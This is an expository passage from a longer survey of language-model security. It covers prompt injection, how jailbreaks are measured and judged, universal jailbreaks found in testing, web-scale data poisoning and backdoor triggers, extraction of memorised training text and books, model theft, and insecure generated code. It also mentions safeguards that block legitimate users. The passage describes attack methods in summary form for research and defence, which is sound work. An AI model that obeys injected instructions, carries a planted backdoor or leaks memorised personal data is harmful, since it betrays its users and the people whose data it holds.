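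Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even a reliable record of where each piece of text came from would not be enough to prevent prompt injection. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant will refuse some approved refunds if it ignores all such claims, and pay some unapproved ones if it believes them all. For any action that a rule forbids, an attacker can describe circumstances that would make the action legitimate, and the assistant cannot tell whether the description is true without further evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this argument informal.

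They also tested whether models do only what a user has asked for. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, many of which invited the assistant to send a reply. Some users had told the assistant to reply, while others had asked only for a summary. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model sent a reply in more than 97% of cases where it had permission, but also in about half of those where it did not. The right response to the same email depended on the user's request, so no rule based on the email alone could have determined it.

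This argument applies to people as well. A clerk who receives the refund request may be unable to judge it from the email, but can telephone the head of department, and a developer could connect an assistant to a register of approvals. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare models with staff at a drive-through restaurant. Hardly any worker would hand over the contents of the cash drawer because a customer asked for them while ordering. Yet a caller posing as a police officer persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their employees. People can be fooled too, but it usually takes more effort than fooling a model. Schneier and Raghavan say that scientists do not know how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from how developers train them.

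The evidence points to two separate failures. In the first, a model follows a third party's instruction as if the user had written it. This is a design weakness that a different architecture might remove. In the second, a system correctly attributes a false statement to a third party but accepts it as true, which could happen to any system that must act on what third parties report. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likewise predicts that separating instructions from data, "if attainable", would stop a large share of prompt injections without fully solving the problem. Researchers do not yet agree on what such a separation would consist of, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists a precise definition among the open questions.

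## Why is a jailbreak harder to define and measure than an adversarial example?

A researcher can check whether an attack on an image classifier worked by comparing two labels, but to check a jailbreak, someone has to read the model's answer and decide whether it is harmful. Rando and colleagues start from this difference in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, which first appeared in February 2025. They argue that security problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate in language models than in earlier systems, and warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

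### Defining success

The success condition for the 8/255 problem fits on one line, but "harmful" text has no such condition, so researchers first used crude substitutes, such as counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of this test failing. When asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, a model instead warned parents about the dangers of detergent. The warning contained no stock refusal phrase, so the test counted it as a successful jailbreak.

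Researchers also disagree about whether an answer has to be correct to count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared automatic ratings with human ones, counted instructions as harmful if they attempted to fulfil the request, even if they would fail in practice. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. Correctness is also hard for human raters to judge. Rando and colleagues point out that people without specialist knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

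The limits on the attacker are just as unclear. In image research, the limit on pixel changes keeps the picture looking the same, so its original label still applies. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would also change the classifier's answer, but it wouldn't count as an attack because the new answer would be correct. A jailbreak has no original label to preserve, because developers want to prevent the harmful answer whatever the prompt was. Researchers therefore let attackers type anything, so jailbreak studies lack the shared limit that made results on images comparable.

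If there is no limit on what an attacker may do, some trivial cases count as attacks. A user could paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which would produce harmful output but reveal no new weakness. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model or remove parts of it. Rando and colleagues note that allowing this would make no sense for an image classifier, since the attacker could train it to be inaccurate.

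### Searching for attacks

The number of possible prompts does not explain why jailbreaks are harder to find than adversarial images. The 8/255 limit allows up to 17 values for each of an image's 3,072 numbers, so the number of permitted versions of one image can be about 3,800 digits long. Attackers still find the damaging versions by following the gradient.

Jailbreaks lack a useful gradient because there is no formula for harm from which to calculate one, and because text changes in whole tokens, whereas a pixel's colour can change slightly. Researchers who want to automate the search for jailbreaks therefore have to optimise a substitute, such as the probability that the answer opens with agreement. Rando and colleagues describe the result as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

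The substitute can also reward the wrong thing. In another example from Davis and colleagues, the model was asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without detection. Its answer began with "Certainly" but explained how to investigate a breach. *A Coin Flip for Safety* followed several attacks as they progressed and found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat. But the raters saw only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged, so the attacks might still have produced more flagged answers over time.

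For these reasons, Rando and colleagues wrote that the strongest attacks on language models often came from human experts, whereas gradient search had found the strongest attacks on classifiers. This also makes defense harder, because Mądry's adversarial training depends on generating strong attacks automatically and in bulk, and human experts can't produce them at that scale.

This part of their case has weakened since 2025. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of malicious requests to the same model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. A search that finds nothing still doesn't prove no attack exists, but this is also true for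 images.

### When a model is the judge

Most researchers now ask a second language model to act as judge. It receives the request and the answer, and decides whether the answer complies. The attack success rate that they report, as a share of all answers, then depends on two kinds of error:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers flagged × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate))

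Suppose an attack produces 100 answers, of which 30 are harmful. Two imaginary judges could report very different results.

| | Harmful answers flagged (of 30) | Harmless answers flagged (of 70) | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 27 | 14 | 41% |
| Judge B | 9 | 1 | 10% |

Judge A overstates the attacker's success, and Judge B misses two-thirds of it. Repeated attempts make the overstatement worse. For example, if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the attacker tries each request 100 times, and one flagged answer counts as success, an attack that never works would have a reported success rate of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming that the errors are independent.

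Real judges differ at least as much. Davis and colleagues used three small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, to judge five attacks, and asked each model the same plain question about whether an answer complied. For one attack, the reported success rate was 6% with a Qwen model as judge, 10% with Ministral and 88% with Gemma. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in how well the attack worked, because the judging model also guided the attack and each figure therefore comes from a separate run. Changing the judge's instructions also changed the result. With Qwen, replacing the plain question with a detailed scoring guide raised the rate for this attack from 6% to 50%.

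Davis and colleagues also tested the judges on human-labelled answers from categories that are easy to misjudge. Gemma wrongly classified 38% of generic refusals as compliance, compared with 3% for Qwen. Among answers with substantial harmful content, Qwen missed 74% and Gemma missed 30%. Qwen therefore behaved like Judge B, and Gemma made more of Judge A's mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used many more human labels. An automatic judge selected answers it rated harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these on a five-point scale. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so people agreed with the judge about 22% of the time. (The paper swaps the two percentages, but its other figures fit the counts.) On a balanced sample, four specialised judge models did only slightly better on average than guessing. The sample left out the obvious refusals that make up most answers and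 are usually easier to classify, so this result is less alarming than the title suggests.

The judge's errors can change which attack looks best. For one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate made up to 10,000 attempts per request. It dropped to last place after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also rate as harmful. This correction removes false alarms but does not add back successes the judge missed, so it would give 27% for Judge A and 9% for Judge B when the true rate is 30%.

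Successful jailbreaks that a judge misses get less attention than false alarms. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six candidate judges on 100 examples and chose the one with the fewest false alarms, which protects against overcounting successful jailbreaks but not against missing real ones. *ADVERSA* (2026) points to another cause of missed jailbreaks. Developers train many models to avoid harmful material, and a judge trained this way may refuse to grade a harmful answer or score it too low. Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

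A judge can also make a defence look better than it is. If a developer filters a model's answers with software that resembles the judge, both will tend to miss the same harmful answers. Rando and colleagues warn that such a defence could score almost perfectly without being effective.

Davis and colleagues propose a different kind of judge, which infers the request from the answer alone and compares the inferred request with the real one. For the attack on which the three judge models' results differed most, this cut the gap between them from 82 percentage points to 12. The method still missed many harmful answers, and the researchers say nobody should use it alone to certify a model as safe.

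### Usefulness and moving targets

A defence also has to leave the model useful, since a model that refused every request would be safe but worthless. Researchers can check whether making an image classifier more robust has reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures, but a language model has no single task to test. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July 2026, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models, and that they can obstruct legitimate users. The tenfold figure does not show how much harmful activity still got through.

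Jailbreak tests are also harder to repeat. A researcher can rerun AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 classifier from years ago and expect the same result. But companies update commercial language models without notice, and the service often includes filters that outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI cautions that its comparison scores come from recent versions of older models and may differ from those in earlier system cards. It also says that readers should generally not compare scores from different cards directly, because its policies, graders and test data change.

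Even official testers have trouble measuring jailbreaks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that the AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

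### Four objections

Rando and colleagues consider the objection to their own argument that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy problems to real attackers. The objection has some merit, since the phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied used whatever worked and observed no limit on pixel changes. But studying realistic attackers doesn't give researchers a way to tell whether a defence has improved. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should state whether they aim to expose a serious danger or to advance scientific understanding. A vague definition of harm is acceptable for the first purpose, but researchers pursuing the second should study a narrow problem with exact rules, such as jailbreaks that may alter a request only within a fixed limit.

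Some argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples because a language model should not give instructions for building explosives in any context. An image classifier's answer of "guacamole", by contrast, is wrong for a cat but right for guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

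The objection is strongest for subjects with few legitimate uses. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that these may be easier to defend without blocking beneficial work, and it found biological misuse among the best-defended areas. The objection is much weaker for computer security. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-5.6* that a model asked to do defensive work does much of the work an attacker would need. A rule against producing such output would also stop programmers from repairing their own software.

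Two objections remain. Some researchers think layers of imperfect safeguards may reduce failures enough, and many believe newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated and secret systems. They also accept that newer models may resist more of the attacks they ordinarily face, but they think resistance to the strongest attack someone can devise has barely improved.

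### Hours instead of percentages

The best evidence of improvement uses a different measure, which is how long the AI Security Institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak that gets forbidden information out of a system. A jailbreak counts only if the answers it produces are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This is a better test of success than whether an answer "complies", because the attacker must obtain something close to the model's full ability.

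The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. In tests on biological misuse, its experts broke the first in 10 minutes but needed more than 7 hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long. The Institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including monitoring software and faster repair of known jailbreaks. However, the comparison covers only two systems, and the experts broke the first by finding and applying a weakness that was already public, whereas they had to invent a new attack for the second.

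Other results from the same team vary widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) put the time at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Across the latest models from different companies, it ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies said a model can therefore look robust in its developer's report and still produce toxic text for the public soon after release.

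More capable models were not reliably safer. The Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

OpenAI's evaluation is consistent with this. The company tests the model without the surrounding safeguards and reports the worst results across attacks that adapt over a conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, so the newer model's trained refusals were not noticeably stronger by this measure. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive", partly because the grader, like the model, has to withstand every attack.

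The surrounding layers did not stop expert attackers either. Penligent, a security company, citing the system card, reports that the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the Institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks.

These results rebut part of the pessimists' case by showing that researchers can measure progress without a formal definition of harm, provided that the same team applies the same success test to each system. Some attacks also now take far more effort, which matters if most attackers give up early. But Rando and colleagues are still right about worst-case security. RobustBench ranks defences by how many images survive the strongest available attacks, and no system that the Institute had examined by the end of 2025 would have passed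 a comparable test for jailbreaks.

The time needed to find a first jailbreak also overstates the effort required of people who use it later. Once someone publishes an attack that took seven hours to find, the next person may need only minutes, as the Institute's experts did with the first system, unless the developer has already blocked it. The updates that make results hard to reproduce are therefore also part of the defence. Developers cannot make such repairs to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and Davies found these models 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

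## How does training on web-scale data change poisoning and data leakage?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections target a finished model, but attackers can also exploit its training data. They can publish material that a developer will later collect for training, or query the finished model to recover parts of the data. Earlier systems faced both risks. Spam filters learned from mail that spammers had written, and membership inference could reveal whose records a classifier had learned from. But developers of generative models train on more text and images than anyone could check, and a model that writes text can reproduce what it learned.

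### How an outsider gets into a dataset

Most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change some training examples. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do this in practice in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten large image datasets. The publisher of such a dataset usually supplies only a list of web addresses with a caption or name for each image, and users download the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names later expire, and anyone can then buy one and put a different picture at the old address.

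Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. They then trained a model on a private copy of the dataset in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of tests. Attacks intended to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsuitable for work succeeded more than 90% of the time.

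Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia, which publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia on a predictable schedule. Developers train on those copies. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but if a malicious edit is live when the software copies the article, it stays in that copy after the site is corrected. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they examined, the median was 8.2%. They thought real attackers would achieve less, because Wikipedia bans abusive users and limits how fast people can edit.

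They found no sign that anyone had carried out the domain attack. The one suspicious domain in an older dataset belonged to a speculator who used it to show ads.

The main remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If the publisher lists a hash for each image, the user's software can discard any picture that no longer matches. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Hash checks also discard harmless images, because resizing a picture changes its hash. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare with, so hashes cannot be used to identify pages that were malicious from the start.

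### 250 documents

Researchers had usually described the amount of poisoned data in a language model's training set as a percentage. In an earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned documents or on their number.

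The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, but gave some of the smaller models half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

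The backdoor was simple. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in a text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i. A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers compared continuations with and without the trigger and counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

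The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

The attacker's task therefore looks very different from the one the percentage view implies. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two views, and its last row shows a hypothetical training set much larger than any in the experiment.

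| Training set | Documents needed if the attacker needs 0.1% | Documents needed if the number is fixed | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | about 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 6 million | 250 | 0.000004% |

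If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, they need more documents as the dataset grows, and the largest models are the safest from poisoning. But if 250 documents are enough for a dataset of any size, a larger dataset makes poisoning easier, because the developer collects from more places where attackers could plant them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. They planted it by resuming the model's training. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to adapt a model. This backdoor made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed roughly as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

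These experiments fall well short of an attack on a commercial product. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in certain circumstances, needs more documents, or whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In the Pythia experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied between set-ups. The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, so they did not have to get them past a developer's filters.

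A working group from a 2023 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, reasoned that poisoned material would probably remain a small share of such vast datasets, making it hard to damage a model's overall performance (Debar, Laskov and colleagues, 2024, *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*). They added that targeted attacks remain feasible, partly because attackers can read much of the public training data and choose subjects it barely covers.

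The new results are compatible with most of this. A backdoor is a targeted attack, and the poisoned models still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent. The remark about sparse subjects may help explain why so few documents were enough, since a rare trigger phrase has few other examples to offset the poisoned ones. But a small percentage of poisoned data is no longer much reassurance against backdoors. A developer who can show that 99.9999% of the 260-billion-token dataset is clean has not ruled one out, because the remaining 0.0001% would be about 155 documents, which is between the number that failed to create a backdoor and the number that succeeded.

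### Weights with an unknown history

Most organisations cannot afford pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. Instead, they fine-tune a model that someone else has pre-trained, and the version they start from may already have been fine-tuned several times by different people. Debar and colleagues call this the model supply chain. They ask who trained the original model, what happened to it afterwards, and whose data was used, but often nobody downstream can answer these questions.

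Conventional security has a close counterpart in the malicious compiler described by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. A compiler turns a programmer's code into software a computer can run. Thompson's compiler inserts a backdoor into the programs it produces, even though their source code looks clean. Debar and colleagues imagine a code-writing model that does the same, and suggest that it could produce more complex and varied backdoors than a compiler that always inserts the same one.

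Reading a model's parameters does not reveal whether it has a backdoor, because nobody can look up a trigger phrase among billions of numbers. Ordinary testing may also miss it. The backdoored Llama models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned scored about as well on standard tests as clean ones, and they behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that resembled the trigger. A customer who tried thousands of sensible questions, or even came close to guessing the phrase, would probably have noticed nothing.

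Each later round of training is another opportunity for an attacker. Companies often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and some models also learn from users' ratings and conversations. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate a contractor, but that researchers have studied this possibility less than poisoning of the public web. (Attackers can also compromise the software packages that load a model, as they can for any other program.)

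Keeping records of where files come from would help, but only if people use them. Carlini and colleagues looked at two face datasets whose publishers already supplied hashes for detecting altered files. For each dataset, they examined the six most popular download scripts they could find on GitHub. Only one script per dataset could check the hashes, and for one of the datasets the user had to run that check separately.

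A hash of a model file would prove less than a hash of a photograph, because it could show that the file had not changed since its publisher released it, but not what was in the training data. To trust the model, a customer would need a record of every stage before release, and companies often keep their training data secret.

### What a model keeps

A language model is trained to give a high probability to the exact next token. For most text, it can do this only by learning general patterns, but it memorises the wording of some passages, particularly those that appear many times in the training data. Earlier models also memorised training data, which is why membership inference works on them, but a classifier that has memorised a patient's file cannot output it.

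*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. A passage is discoverably memorised if the model completes it when given its opening. It is extractably memorised if an attacker who has never seen the training data can get the model to produce it. Earlier work had estimated that many models discoverably memorise roughly 1% of their training data, but the best attack on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had verifiably extracted only about 0.00001% of that model's training data.

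Most of this gap came from the difficulty of checking outputs, as existing attacks had been working much better than anyone could verify. Earlier researchers had searched the web by hand to see whether a model's output was a copy. Nasr and colleagues built a searchable index of the training data for nine open models and generated a billion tokens from each. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of those tokens were in sequences of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in the training data.

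Under the same kind of attack, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output consisted of such copies. Nasr and colleagues then found a way to make it abandon its conversational style, after which it produced memorised text about 150 times as often. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. These included code, poems, parts of research papers and the personal details of dozens of people. Of the responses they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

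The researchers could confirm a passage only if it also appeared in nine terabytes of public web data, so the attack did not expose anything that had always been secret. The attack still matters for privacy, because taking down a web page does not remove its contents from a model. The confirmed total was too low. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 responses, they found copies of 150, compared with 70 in the nine terabytes.

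Nasr and colleagues then gave ChatGPT the opening of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from it. It completed the next 50 tokens exactly in only 3.5% of cases. A developer who relied on this standard test would have concluded that the model had memorised almost none of the text it had just produced.

As far as Nasr and colleagues could tell, the attack worked only on that version of ChatGPT. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing. More broadly, they found that training a model to behave as an assistant had hidden memorised text without removing it.

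### Whole books

Later studies used novels, which are long and distinctive enough to rule out coincidence. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

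Each factor is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. Even if every correct token had a probability of 90%, the product p would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, then moved ten characters further into the book and repeated the calculation.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel and of George Orwell's *1984*. Starting from the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the researchers generated a nearly perfect copy of the rest.

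Commercial systems add refusals and filters, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They used a strict measure:

share recovered = words in long, near-exact passages ÷ words in the book

A passage had to contain at least 100 matching words and appear in the right order. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

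| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run | Jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between models. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may have memorised more. The book was also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, most of them chosen because Llama had memorised them heavily, and most experiments still recovered 10% or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the attempt failed, as expected.

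Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text that it previously refused to quote. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, a plausible task for a writing assistant. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text from books by more than 30 other authors.

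Liu and colleagues report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, but their measure is much looser than that of Ahmed and colleagues. It counts any match of five words or more and combines the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. By this measure, the models reproduced an average of about 49% of a book in the tests on unfamiliar authors. Of the words counted, 77% came from matches of five to nine words and 5.6% from runs of more than 50, so on a rough calculation the long runs covered about 3% of the text. That share was much higher for some books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

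Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o never produced a matching run longer than 26 words before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and widely available online, released about as much text from Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami had. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories released very little. Since the text of Atwood's novel isn't in Woolf's or Murakami's books, the models must have learned it earlier. Liu and colleagues also tested a Llama model before and after its training as an assistant. It reproduced a great deal of text before that training and almost none afterward, and fine-tuning restored most of what had disappeared.

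This is awkward for companies that sell fine-tuning, because a customer with an ordinary commercial purpose could weaken the protection unintentionally. It also matters in copyright cases. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. Two US courts have held that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright, partly because the authors had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. A German court has ruled that text memorised inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, and that ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

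Memorisation of famous novels is a poor guide to the average privacy risk, because copies and quotations of these books appear all over the web and models memorise repeated text more readily. A model would be much less likely to reproduce a private letter that appeared once in its training data. But ChatGPT did reproduce individuals' contact details, so some people's personal information can leak even if the average risk is low.

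### When is a text "in" the training data?

Membership inference is well defined for a clinic's database, where a patient's record was either in the training set or not. Membership is not as clearly defined for text from the web, because people quote, reprint and lightly edit one another's writing.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) measured how much of the text held out of a large public training set also occurred inside it. On average, the training set contained 32.5% of the seven-token runs in held-out Wikipedia articles, 39.3% of those in held-out scientific preprints and 41.0% of those in held-out biomedical papers. The model had therefore seen large parts of the texts that the membership inference test treated as unseen.

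Attacks did badly under these conditions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one attack scored 0.516 on Wikipedia and another 0.512 on the biomedical papers. When the researchers kept only held-out texts with no more than 20% overlap, the scores rose to 0.666 and 0.792, because removing the texts that most resembled the training data made the task easier. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a public benchmark that offers several such limits on overlap, so a score means little unless it is reported with the limit used.

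One response is to define membership by degree. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) counts a text as a member if it shares at least one run of n tokens with any training document. Suppose someone changes the 51st token of a 100-token passage from a training document. The edited passage is not a member if n is 100, but it is one if n is 50, because its first 50 tokens are unchanged. If n is very low, nearly every English text counts as a member. No value of n is the correct one, so whether a text is a member depends on the value the researcher chooses.

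The edited passage also shows why deleting a document may achieve little. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), models sometimes complete a text word for word although they never saw that exact text in training. The paper tested OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and found that many of the passages it had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. If a developer removed one version, the model could still learn the wording from the others.

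Ahmed and colleagues rely on a form of the argument that a model can reproduce a text only if that text was in its training data. The argument holds up well for their results, because a model is very unlikely to assemble a near-exact passage of several thousand words from scattered quotations. It is weaker for a passage of 50 tokens, which the model might have learned from a quotation in a review. Liu and colleagues therefore searched two large collections of web text for the passages they had recovered. About 90% of the passages longer than 150 words appeared in neither collection, while 80 of the 81 test books were in known collections of pirated books. The researchers call this strong circumstantial evidence that the developers had trained on complete copies.

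Someone worried about their own data may learn more by asking what a stranger could get the model to reveal than by asking whether a particular document was in the training set. Extraction tests address the first question directly, but a failed extraction attempt does not prove that the model has memorised nothing, as ChatGPT showed.

### Copying the model itself

An attacker may want the model more than its training data. Debar and colleagues list model theft first among attack objectives because training a large model takes computing power and data that few people have. They add that a thief could alter the stolen model to carry out further attacks. A stolen copy would also run without the original's monitoring and filters.

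As with a classifier, the basic method is to train a substitute on the original's answers, but a language model's answers can contain far more information. A classifier returns a label and perhaps a confidence score, while a language model may return several hundred words of worked explanation, already in the form that another developer needs for training. Nasr and colleagues calculated that a billion tokens from one of OpenAI's models would have cost $2,000 in 2023. That is enough for two million answers of 500 tokens each. These answers would not provide a complete copy of the model, but someone could use them to fine-tune an open-weight model and avoid the cost of pre-training.

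Successful copying is harder to define for language models than for classifiers, because two language models can give equally good answers that have few sentences in common. Someone copying a model may also want only one ability, such as programming, and not care whether the rest matches.

Another reason resemblance is weak evidence that one model copied another is that both may have learned from the same pirated library. Liu and colleagues found that three models from different companies tended to reproduce the same books and the same parts of them. The correlation between models in how much of each book they reproduced was at least 0.90. The researchers attribute this mainly to shared training data.

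Companies can search their request logs for attempts to copy their models, but a copier's requests may look much like a large customer's. Facebook could delay its spam filter's response to keep attackers uncertain, but a company that sells answers cannot withhold them in this way.

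## How does generated code introduce vulnerabilities when nobody is attacking?

When a language model makes a mistake in a program, the flaw stays until someone repairs it, and anyone who finds it before then can exploit it on every computer that runs the program. A spam filter's mistake, by comparison, puts one message in the wrong folder. Zhu and colleagues discuss insecure code under "fool" because the model may simply have done what a programmer asked. Predictive models barely had this problem, and the closest earlier counterpart is the insecure code that human programmers write.

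Generated code can be insecure for three main reasons. The model may reproduce insecure patterns from its training data, it may lack information about the security requirements of the system the code is for, or it may name a software package that does not exist.

### The likeliest code

In June 2021, GitHub released Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It used an OpenAI model trained on public code. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* that such a model generates the most likely continuation of the code so far, which may not be the best one. If most public examples of an operation are insecure, the most likely continuation is insecure too. For a login page, Copilot's top suggestion was a database query that left the page open to SQL injection.

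Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could contain a known weakness. Copilot's completions produced 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable. The researchers checked each result only for the weakness that the unfinished program was designed to test, and they did not check whether the code worked. They tested a 2021 preview version of Copilot, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

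The code already in the prompt also affects how secure the generated code is. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models on tasks that included reading a settings file in a format called YAML. The Python prompt imported a loader that is unsafe for files from strangers, and 80% of the working Python programs were insecure, mostly because they used that loader. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none of the working programs were insecure. Another task was to check the signature on a login token. In Go, 73% of working programs were insecure, compared with 4% in Python, whose library will not decode a token unless the programmer names the signing method. Library designers can therefore prevent some flaws whichever model writes the code.

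### Requirements that nobody stated

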